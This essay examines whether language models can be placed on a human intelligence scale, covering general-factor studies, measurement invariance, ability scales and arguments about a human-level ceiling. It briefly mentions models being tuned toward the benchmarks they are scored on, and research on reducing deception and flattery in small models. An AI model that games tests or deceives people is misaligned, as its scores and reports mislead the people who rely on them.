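Large models can often do an unfamiliar task immediately after seeing a few examples in the context window, an ability that BabyLM's small models lacked. This complicates the claim that models are slow learners. A frontier model seems to learn very slowly in training and quickly but temporarily in use, and it needs billions of tokens of training before it can learn much from context. People have something similar in working memory and long-term memory, but they can move what they learn from the first to the second, often overnight.

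One technical reason developers don't let a model's weights keep changing after release is that networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material. There are also commercial reasons. A model that learned separately from each customer would need a separate copy for each, and what it had learned might be lost when a better model came out. It would also no longer be the model that the developer had tested for safety. If the main obstacles are commercial, continual learning could arrive fairly quickly once it became worth paying for, but if there is a deeper technical problem, it may need a different kind of model. The evidence doesn't show which is true.

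Sutskever thinks a model's ability to learn matters more than how many tasks it can do at release. He points out that a person isn't an "artificial general intelligence" in the usual sense, because people have to learn jobs rather than starting out able to do them all. The superintelligence he has in mind would be like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can become a programmer or a doctor by working as one. Under the DeepMind report's very different standard, a system must outperform large groups of experts. A model with fixed weights might meet that standard but not Sutskever's.

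### Sutskever's two students

In the same interview, Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One wants to be the best, so he practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the top competitors. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel chose the second. Sutskever said models are like the first student "but even more", because developers collect every competition problem ever set, generate more variations and train on all of them.

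He used the comparison to explain why models did so well on hard tests but failed at ordinary work. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, then brings back the first when told about the second. He suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, design their reinforcement learning around the tests they want their models to do well on. But he thinks the basic problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

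How much faster the second student learns depends on the shape of the learning curve. If skill grows in proportion to hours of practice, she learns 100 times as fast. But practice usually brings diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in practice adds the same amount of skill, starting from one hour, then 10,000 hours is four increases and 100 hours is two, so she learns only twice as fast. The same uncertainty applies to models, which is another reason not to treat 270,000 as a measure of how badly they learn.

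Whatever the exact figure, the two students' equal scores support different predictions. The second student's score suggests that she would do well at something new, such as designing databases, after another 100 hours. The first student's score is much weaker evidence of how well that student would do. In 2019, Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skills, given its experience and built-in advantages. By his definition, a model could outscore everyone alive and still be less intelligent than a child who acquires skills more efficiently.

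People's intelligence test scores predict so much about their lives partly because they reflect how fast people learn, and fast learners go on learning in fields the test didn't cover. If a model reached the same score through exposure to training data, the score doesn't support the same predictions, even if it is accurate. This is a serious problem for placing machines on the human scale of intelligence.

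Exposure affects people's scores too. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found in 2018 that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by about one to five points. But two people of the same age in the same country might differ by a few years of school, not by a factor of thousands.

Sutskever's comparison is an analogy, not an experiment. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before her 100 hours, he could say only that she had the "it" factor and that he had known someone like that at university. His company also depends on the idea that there is a better way for machines to learn. Models have improved a great deal since the interview, so his example of the recurring bug is weaker evidence than it was. Still, one would expect the first student to improve with more training too.

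### When only the finished ability matters

One reply is that people who rely on a skill don't care how long it took to learn. A patient with a rare disease wants the right diagnosis, whether her doctor read one textbook or a million. Likewise, a model's correct proof of a theorem is valid however much training the model needed.

This reply is stronger for machines than for people, because developers can copy a trained model. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn a skill. If more than 1,000 people would otherwise have to learn it, the model needs less practice than all of them combined, and its copies need no further practice. The reply seems right for work that changes little and that many people do, such as translating letters or checking tax returns.

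*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* is mostly sceptical about rapid progress, but accepts that models might go far beyond people in mathematics and perhaps programming, because a computer can check the answers and so supply as much practice as anyone wants.

The reply fails when the necessary experience is scarce or doesn't exist yet. A new employee has to learn which of the company's rules people actually follow and what the boss means by "soon". A person might learn either from five corrections, but a model that learned 100 times more slowly would need 500, more than any manager would give. Patel guesses that Sutskever's recruits become worth their pay within six months. Notes and long context windows provide part of what a model needs to learn on the job, and will provide more as they improve, but the company can't supply a million examples of its own habits.

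Robots can practise a movement millions of times in simulation, but Sutskever thinks real-world training still can't teach them a new skill as quickly as a person learns one. Learning is harder still in the early weeks of an epidemic, when doctors facing an unknown disease may have 30 patients to learn from, and there is no larger set of cases to train on until many more people fall ill. A model can draw on everything written about other diseases, which may be enough if the new one resembles them. If it doesn't, the model's ability to learn from those 30 patients matters more than what it already knows.

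## Whether one general ability explains the scores of people and of models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904, and psychologists have since found the same pattern in many cultures. For example, a doctor who quickly makes sense of an unfamiliar disease is probably also better than average at arithmetic, vocabulary and puzzles about shapes. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a statistical dimension called the general factor, or *g*.

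If models' abilities correlate as people's do, a model's success at mathematics is a reason to expect success at medicine or business. If they don't, even far surpassing people in one field would be weak evidence of a model's ability in another. Researchers have used Spearman's methods to look for a general factor in models.

### How to extract a general factor

Researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each person or model and a column for each test. For each pair of tests, they calculate a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores fit a rising straight line exactly and 0 if they have no straight-line relation. The correlations below come from Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study of 591 models, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

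| | Common sense | Word problems | Mathematical knowledge | Ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Word problems | 0.58 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mathematical knowledge | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Ambiguous sentences | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 1 |

Suppose that each score is a mixture of one factor common to all the tests and something peculiar to that test. The correlation between two tests then equals the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the common factor. Leaving out ambiguous sentences for now, there are three correlations and three unknown loadings. For word problems,

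loading² = (0.58 × 0.80) / 0.61 ≈ 0.76,

so the loading is about 0.87. The same method gives 0.92 for mathematical knowledge and 0.67 for common sense. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, and the average for these three tests is 68 per cent.

A single factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so the test of ambiguous sentences provides a check on whether one factor is enough. Its correlations with the two mathematical tests both imply a loading of about 0.79. Multiplying that by the loading for common sense predicts a correlation of 0.53 between the ambiguous-sentence and common-sense tests, but the actual correlation is 0.95. These two tests must therefore share something beyond the single factor, perhaps because both require the model to complete a short piece of everyday text sensibly. Ilić and Gignac allowed for this overlap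 in their analysis, along with a narrower factor for reading and specialist knowledge.

Other researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. The result, called the first principal component, depends partly on how many tests there are. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, its share of the variance is

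(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation, *r* = 0.5, the first principal component explains 60 per cent of the variance in scores for five tests but only 51 per cent for 39 tests.

A general factor describes how members of a group differ from one another, not a quantity inside each member. If everyone on Earth were an identical clone, their scores would differ only by luck, so the scores wouldn't correlate across tests and *g* would vanish, even though each clone could think as well as before. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, similarly point out that an ability that nearly every model in a sample has, or that nearly every one lacks, cannot appear as a factor.

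A strong general factor therefore doesn't imply a high level of ability. A group of very weak models could have a general factor as strong as that of a group of very capable models.

### Why people's scores go together

Spearman's explanation was a common cause, which he called mental energy. Later psychologists proposed more specific candidates, such as the speed of mental processing or the efficiency of a network connecting the front and sides of the brain.

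In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different tests can correlate without a common cause. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small processes that vary independently from person to person, and every test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. That is close to the average of 0.45 to 0.50 that psychologists find. Everyone would have a *g* score, but it would only summarize many unrelated processes.

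Another possibility, called mutualism, is that abilities help one another grow. A child with a good memory learns more words, which makes reading easier, and reading gives her knowledge that makes new material easier to remember. Abilities that were unrelated at first would become correlated as children grew up.

Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity, which the evidence firmly supports, from *g* as a single mental capacity that causes the regularity. Different sets of tests rank people in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.95 between the resulting general factors, so *g* depends little on which tests a psychologist chooses. But this doesn't show that a single capacity causes *g*, because Thomson's 1,000 processes would also produce stable rankings if each set of tests drew on enough of them.

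If *g* reflects one underlying capacity, an engineer who learned to increase it could improve all of a machine's abilities at once. If *g* comes from overlapping processes, there is no single thing to increase, although improving a widely used process would still help with many tasks.

### What makes people differ

Genes account for much of the variation in people's scores. Heritability is the share of the variation within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. In 2010 Claire Haworth and colleagues combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries and estimated the heritability of general cognitive ability at 41 per cent at age nine and 66 per cent at 17. These figures describe differences between people, so they do not mean that 66 per cent of one teenager's intelligence comes from her genes. They could also change if schools became more or less equal.

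No single gene explains much of the difference in people's test scores. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues studied 1.1 million people and found 1,271 genetic variants associated with years of schooling, each with a tiny effect. A score that added up such effects predicted only 7 to 10 per cent of the variance in performance on cognitive tests.

Brain size doesn't explain much either. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in IQ.

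The weak link with brain size leads to a puzzle that the AI researcher Beren Millidge has described. Language models improve slowly with size. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls in proportion to

(number of parameters)^(−0.076).

Doubling the number of parameters therefore reduces the error by only about 5 per cent. If brains follow a similar rule, human brains should perform much alike, because healthy adult brains rarely differ in volume by a factor of two. In the sample of 46 men that Scott Alexander used, the largest brain was about 1.4 times the size of the smallest. By Kaplan's formula, that difference would reduce the error by less than 3 per cent. Yet some people make scientific discoveries while others struggle with simple written instructions.

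Millidge considers several solutions. One is that a small reduction in error may make many new tasks possible once a learner is near the human level. If so, the puzzle supports the upward inference, because further small reductions could bring further large gains in what a machine can do.

Another possibility is that people differ less than they think. Test designers leave out questions that everybody or nobody can answer, so tests concentrate on the narrow range of tasks where people differ. Millidge doubts that this is the whole explanation, because that range includes useful tasks such as inventing new technology.

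Like Grace, he also considers harmful mutations, which he suggests might make the brain's signals noisier. Small differences in noise could matter a lot in long chains of reasoning. Someone who makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps will complete a 100-step argument without error 37 per cent of the time. Someone who makes a mistake in 2 per cent of steps will do so only 13 per cent of the time, although the two people would seem almost identical on one-step problems. Noise would also fit the finding that people with higher IQs tend to react slightly faster, since people with noisier signals need longer to be sure of what they have seen.

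If mutations explain why people differ in intelligence, a machine that matched the brain's scale without the faults caused by those mutations might be well above the human range from the start.

Finally, some people might have a better brain architecture. Millidge thinks this is less likely, because different architectures should produce distinct groups of people rather than a smooth bell curve. He favours a combination of harmful mutations and the first explanation, in which small reductions in error make many tasks possible. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another, and all of them assume that brains and language models follow similar scaling laws.

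### What makes models differ

Models differ from one another for reasons that barely apply to people. The smallest models in Ilić and Gignac's sample had about 100 million parameters, and some had more than 80 billion, over 800 times as many. Developers also train models on very different amounts of text and with different methods, whereas all human brains grow and learn in broadly the same way.

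Release dates also affect how strongly models' scores on different tests correlate. Psychologists usually test a norm group within a year or two, but researchers often compare models from 2019 with models from 2025. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that models released far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any test, which raises the correlations.

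*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that the general factor in models often just stands in for the number of parameters. Age would have a similar effect if a researcher gave a set of tests to children aged from four to sixteen and ignored their ages. The sixteen-year-olds would beat the four-year-olds on every test, so the general factor would look very large, but it would mostly represent age. Kearns says standard factor analysis works well for people because human populations have no scaling law like the one that links a model's size to its scores. When Kearns built a statistical model that accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved.

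### How strong the general factor is in models

Ilić and Gignac conducted the largest of these studies. They began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Their 12 tests covered reading, mathematics, specialist knowledge and everyday reasoning. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50 per cent it usually accounts for in people.

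Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among models than among people, partly because the models' scores are measured more precisely. Random error weakens correlations, and people get tired or distracted, while a model can answer 10,000 questions without a break. Reliability, which would be 1 if scores had no random error, was typically about 0.97 for the models and perhaps 0.78 for a human subtest. Dividing each average correlation by its reliability raises the human figure from about 0.47 to 0.60 and the models' figure from 0.73 to 0.75, which narrows the gap from 0.26 to 0.15.

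The tests were also fairly similar to one another, since none involved pictures or spatial reasoning. And even after near-duplicates were removed, the 591 models weren't 591 independent cases, because most models on such leaderboards are modified versions of a few originals.

Model size accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in the general factor. Most of the gain came below ten billion parameters, and improvement was slower after that. So size can't be the whole explanation, though larger models usually also learn from more text, and Ilić and Gignac couldn't measure how much.

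They leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training, and so call it "artificial general ability". But they cite an argument that the evidence is stronger for achievement, because a proper test of intelligence needs unfamiliar problems and nobody can be sure what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. Their own tests relied heavily on knowledge and school mathematics.

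Krakauer's study is smaller but follows changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 tests, though more than half the scores were missing. Only 19 models had complete results on a core set of five tests, and for those the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. After he removed the general upward trend over time, it still explained 77 per cent. General improvement over time therefore explains part of the pattern, but models that do better than others from the same period on one test also tend to do better on the rest.

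Krakauer then divided the models by period, using four tests.

| Period | Models | Share of variance taken by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He interprets the fall to 64 per cent as a sign of specialisation, as developers moved from making models larger to training them to reason and use tools. This is a reasonable guess, but four models are too few to support it. Even with random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would explain roughly 60 per cent of the variance, because scores on different tests often correlate by chance when there are so few models. Models released close together also differ less in overall ability, which weakens correlations, just as IQ seems to matter less within a physics department.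 When Krakauer instead kept adding new models to the old ones, the share stayed above 90 per cent.

Another of his analyses gives better evidence of specialisation. After removing the general factor from the core set, he found that models that did unusually well on competition mathematics for their overall level also did unusually well on graduate-level science questions. Models that did unusually well on school arithmetic problems also did so on short programming tasks, but tended to do worse on the science questions. These differences were small compared with the general factor.

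Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used a more varied set of tests, including some in which models operate a computer or play a game. The first component explained about half the variance in scores, much as it does in people. The analysis filled in many missing scores from those of similar models, which can strengthen any pattern already in the data.

Not every study has found a single dominant factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The ADeLe Team blame such disagreements on narrow sets of tests and on new models constantly replacing old ones. The results for models can change within months, whereas the structure of human abilities has stayed much the same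 for decades.

### Deep and contingent generality

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which models' scores would correlate across tasks. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is increase it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers have to work on individually, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

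In the contingent world, suppose one company spends $10 million each on training data for law, programming and chemistry, and another spends $100 million on each. The second company's model will probably score higher in all three subjects. A researcher who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor, even though nothing either model learned about law helped it with chemistry.

Scores alone can't show which of the two worlds we are in, for the same reason that people's scores couldn't show whether Spearman or Thomson was right. An experiment that psychologists can't run on people could help. Developers could train one copy of a model on chemistry, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two on law. The copy trained on chemistry would be better at law in the deep world but not in the contingent one. The result might also depend on the pair of subjects, since training on programming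 could help with mathematics more than with poetry.

Epoch AI suggests a different check, testing models on unusual tasks that developers haven't trained them for. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Tests that leading models do badly on also attract more attention, so the available examples aren't a fair sample.

The history of AI includes cases of both kinds. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models beat specialised programs at many language tasks after learning only to predict text. Epoch AI found a weak second component in its data, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it because, relative to their overall level, they were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and this hadn't made the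 models exceptional at mathematics. That is slight evidence for the contingent world, because the component was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Models could keep improving in either world. In the contingent world, though, developers would have to pay for every improvement, and progress would be slowest where training data are scarce or expensive. Superhuman performance in mathematics would then be only weak evidence that models would become superhuman at diplomacy.

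### What an IQ test measures in a model

Even a strong general factor in models wouldn't show that it is the same thing as *g* in people. That requires measurement invariance, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define with a simple model of a test. The score on question *i* is

*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*,

where *ξ* is the hidden trait, *λᵢ* is how strongly the question reflects it, *αᵢ* sets how easy the question is, and *εᵢ* is random error. Measurement invariance means that two test-takers with the same *ξ* have the same chances of each possible score, whichever group they come from.

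An English vocabulary test fails this condition if some test-takers grew up speaking Korean. A Korean speaker and an English speaker could be equally intelligent but get very different scores. The test might still rank people sensibly within each group, but a comparison between the groups would be wrong.

The condition can fail even between generations in the same country. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found in several of these datasets that the tests hadn't measured quite the same thing in each generation, so the rise couldn't be a simple increase in *g*. We therefore can't assume that the condition holds between people and language models.

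Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a human test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. Their clearest example comes from personality tests, which often include opposite statements such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both, the scorer reverses the second answer to 2, and the average is 3. Typical human averages lie between about 2.9 and 3.7, so a model that gives the same answer to every statement can seem to have a normal human personality.

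They propose that researchers stop using human tests on AI and develop tests designed for it. The evidence that human tests fail on AI is stronger for personality tests than for intelligence tests, where an answer is right or wrong and a model can't get a high score by repeating itself. For intelligence tests, they mainly argue that nobody has established the condition, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to treat a model's IQ like a person's. Checking the condition would also require a representative sample of models, and nobody has agreed on what that would be.

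Headlines usually report an AI model's IQ without evidence that one general ability explains its scores. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) plots the scores of leading models on two tests and finds a steep rise on both. Mensa Norway has published one of the tests online, while the other's questions are kept offline. In April 2025 the website Tracking AI gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 136 on the Mensa Norway test but 116 on the offline one. A person who scored 136 would be ahead of about 99 per cent of the population, and one who scored 116 would be ahead of about 86 per cent. The model may have seen the published puzzles or close copies of them in training, or the offline test may just be harder for models. In either case, the 136 is o3's score on one set of puzzles and can't be taken as a measure of its general ability.

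A single IQ score can also hide differences between abilities that would be extraordinary in a person. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) compared several models with the norm group of the Wechsler test for adults. Most models were at or above the 99.5th percentile for working memory and the 98th for verbal comprehension, but those that could process images were between the 0.1th and 10th percentiles for reasoning about visual patterns. On the IQ scale, those results are about 139, 131 and 54 to 81. Their average might still be close to an ordinary person's score. Newer models are much better with images, so this particular gap is out of date.

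A model that solves 30 out of 35 puzzles can solve puzzles of that kind, and a later model that solves 34 is better at them. But a model's score doesn't support the same predictions about other work that a person's score would.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Measuring the tasks first is one way to avoid depending on a population. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduces 18 scales for rating what a task demands. Most cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, or knowledge of fields such as natural science. Two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

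A classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five people who rated a sample of questions on the scales agreed fairly well with each other, and OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed well with their joint ratings. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

A model's level on one scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success, measured on questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test, that percentage would fall below 40, but the level would still be 4.3. Unlike a rank, the level also doesn't change when other developers release better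 models.

The researchers tested 15 models and found that different kinds of training improved different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Training models to reason step by step made them better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, even when the models were fairly small. The result for understanding other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

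These profiles can help predict which questions a model will get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, a predictor using the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy each question is to guess rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This fell to 81 per cent for kinds of task that the predictor hadn't seen, and to 75 per cent for entirely new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but that figure matches GPT-4o's result on this measure for familiar tasks, and its result for unfamiliar tasks was 85 per cent.

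The method could give people and machines a common standard, because a task's demands don't depend on who attempts it. But it doesn't prove that minds have 18 abilities, because the researchers chose the scales in advance and some of the ratings are closely correlated. There were also too few very hard questions to measure the best models accurately, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Uneven abilities

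Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still have uneven capability profiles, although the ADeLe Team think it inconsistent to believe both. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, while an uneven profile describes how one model's performance varies across tasks. Suppose three models score 90, 94 and 98 on mathematics, and 20, 24 and 28 on judging research plans. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between the models, yet every model is excellent at mathematics and poor at judging research plans.

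Two results from 2026 show a similar pattern. In September, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. *TASTE*, published a month earlier by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model's score was clearly below the human estimate and barely distinguishable from chance.

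Newer models did no better. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, where two other recent models scored near chance. The sample is too small to show that models are getting worse at judging research, but there is no sign that their progress in mathematics has made them better at this.

One likely reason is that developers can check mathematical answers automatically but not research proposals. Models do much better at research when they can measure the results. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents found ways to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

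*TASTE* might also underestimate the models, because its labels are experts' opinions. A model that disagreed with the experts could sometimes be right, and the only way to find out would be to carry out both projects.

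## Whether training on human text keeps a model near human level

*TASTE* uses expert opinions as its answer key, and language models learn from the writing of the same kind of people. It isn't obvious how a model could come to know better than such people when its training rewards it for predicting what they would write. If it can't, the upward inference fails for language models.

### The argument for a ceiling

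In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, Roger Dearnaley makes a detailed case for a ceiling on the intelligence of models trained on human text. In pretraining, a model does well by predicting what the writer of a page wrote next. If the writer was an average person, a larger model imitates an average person more accurately, rather than writing like a genius. A model's size limits how clever a character it can simulate, but a large model can still simulate a dull one. Nobody with an IQ of 1,000 wrote any of the training text, so the model has no examples of such writing to learn from.

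Dearnaley allows that a model trained on human text could exceed human ability in two ways. Some text, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, is the work of groups who argued over it and revised it many times, and a large model could learn to write such text in one go, which would already be a superhuman skill. Developers can also ask the model to play a character cleverer than anyone in the data, which requires it to extrapolate from the differences between less and more intelligent writers.

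Predicting what a cleverer person would do gets harder as the gap in ability grows. It is easy to guess that she would solve familiar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, and fairly easy to guess that she would reliably solve problems that others solve only now and then. It is much harder to guess what she would do with problems that nobody less clever could ever solve. It is harder still to imagine someone whose peers, teachers and predecessors were all as clever as she was. Dearnaley compares the model's position to that of film writers, whose supposed geniuses make mistakes that clever viewers can see coming.

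He thinks a model trained on text by people with IQs of 80 to 160 might extrapolate to about 240, which he considers a generous estimate. To go further, developers would need at least an internet's worth of text written at that level, which only the models themselves could write.

To estimate the cost, Dearnaley uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 DeepMind result on which the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. He supposes that simulating someone *k* times as intelligent takes at least *k* times as many parameters. The model then needs *k* times as much text, and each word of that text takes *k* times as much computation to write, so the new text costs

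*k* × *k* = *k*²

times as much as the old. For a step from 100 to 240, *k* is 2.4 and the cost is 5.76 times that of generating an internet at the human level. Developers got the first internet almost free, because people had already written it. If computing power also grows *k*-fold between rounds, each round takes *k*²/*k*, or *k*, times as long as the one before. If the first round took a year, the second would take 2.4 years and the third almost six.

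Dearnaley's numbers are guesses. He admits that he chose one uncertain exponent because it gave an interesting result, and he asks readers to notice the word "May" in his title. IQ also has no true zero, so "2.4 times as intelligent" has no clear meaning. But the argument doesn't depend on the numbers if a model can't go far beyond the best text it has learned from, and if better text takes a lot of resources to produce. Dearnaley thinks any kind of machine would face this difficulty, because a mind can reach its full ability only in a culture built by minds as clever as itself. Henrich gives a similar account of how people became powerful.

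### Predicting and imitating

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model's ability is not limited by the ability of the people who wrote its training text. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the page could have multiplied 83 and 97 to get 8,051. Because the product comes first, a model has to factor 8,051 to predict the next number correctly, which is much harder than multiplying. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but no published method can factor the product in practice.

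Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in a laboratory, which the scientists only had to observe but a model has to predict. A news story may report an event that nobody could have foreseen. An author may have spent days on a page, while the model has only a small, fixed amount of computation to predict each token. A writer makes mistakes without effort, but a reader has to know her very well to predict which ones.

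The scoring rule for pretraining keeps rewarding such feats. A model that gives probability *p* to the token that comes next receives a penalty of −ln *p*. The penalty is 6.9 if the model gives that token a probability of one in 1,000, and zero if it is certain of the token. Nothing in the formula refers to human ability, so training keeps favoring better predictions after the model reaches human level.

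Yudkowsky also says that predicting human text is harder than being a human. Some commenters on his essay agree that the scoring rule doesn't cap a model at human level, but they reject this comparison because being a human has no maximum score either, and a cleverer person would do better at it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people are predictors too, since their brains constantly guess what they will sense next.

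A model's ability may have a limit even if its training task has none. Natural selection kept favouring better eyesight in hawks, but hawks still can't see bacteria. Much of what a model has left to learn from text may also be trivia, such as which surname a novelist chose. Memorising a few million more facts may reduce the penalty for wrong predictions more easily than learning to work out the results of experiments.

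Yudkowsky and Dearnaley are also partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone less clever than herself and reproduces his mistakes without being prone to them. Dearnaley could accept that playing the part well takes great insight and still point out that the audience sees an average man. A pretrained model may therefore have abilities that never show in what it writes, and whether it stays near human level depends largely on whether further training can bring them out.

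### How averaging beats the people averaged

Even pure imitation can produce something better than everyone imitated. Suppose three judges each reach the wrong verdict 30 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

or 21.6 per cent. With 101 such judges, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

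A language model can work like this kind of vote even if nobody designed it to. Its probabilities for the next token roughly match how often different writers would choose each one. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in a chess position, and 20 per cent make each of three different blunders. A model that picks moves in those proportions plays like a randomly chosen player. But users can lower a setting called temperature, which makes the model favour likely tokens more strongly. At temperature τ, the model's chance of choosing an option with original probability *p* becomes proportional to *p*^(1/τ). At τ = 0.5, the best move's share rises from 40 to 57 per cent. Near zero, the model plays the best move almost every time, even though only 40 per cent of the players it learned from did.

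Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration in *Transcendence*. They proved that, under simple assumptions, a model that gives each answer exactly as often as the crowd does can't beat the best person in the crowd. Then they trained small language models on games from the chess site Lichess, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models saw only moves written as text, without a board or an explanation of the rules. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

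At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 per cent against them. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. That fits the explanation, because a weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

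A third model learned from players rated up to 1500 and didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of variety in its data, presumably because better players more often choose the same move, including the same wrong one. Lichess gives newcomers a rating of 1500. The experiment shows that averaging many weak players can produce a decent amateur, but not that averaging many grandmasters would produce a superhuman player.

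Choosing the most common answer makes shared mistakes worse. If a trick question leads 70 per cent of people to the same wrong answer, a person picked at random still has a 30 per cent chance of being right, but a model that always gives the most common answer will be wrong every time. For centuries, most European scholars who wrote about motion followed Aristotle in thinking that heavier things fall faster. A model that gave the most common answer in their books would have repeated that mistake every time.

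### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model can outperform the writers of its training data. The researchers used facts about fictional people and places, so they knew exactly what each source believed. They first reproduced the averaging result. Each simulated writer knew only 20 per cent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, but a model trained on text from 100 of these writers answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

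In the next experiment, each writer had a speciality and knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts. When there were enough writers and they mostly kept to subjects they knew, the model was almost always right. This is one way a model can avoid mistakes that most people share. Most people may have the same wrong idea about contract law, but lawyers write most of the text about it, so a model can learn the lawyers' answer. This depends on people writing more about what they understand, which is a reasonable assumption for contract law but less so for diets.

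In both experiments, at least one writer already knew each answer. Sometimes nobody knows the answer, although the facts needed to work it out have all been published. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two sets of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, have unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a later clinical trial supported him.

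Nobody can read enough to find many connections between scientific specialities. If science has 5,000 specialities, there are about 12.5 million pairs of them, and a model trained on the literature of all 5,000 could in principle consider every pair.

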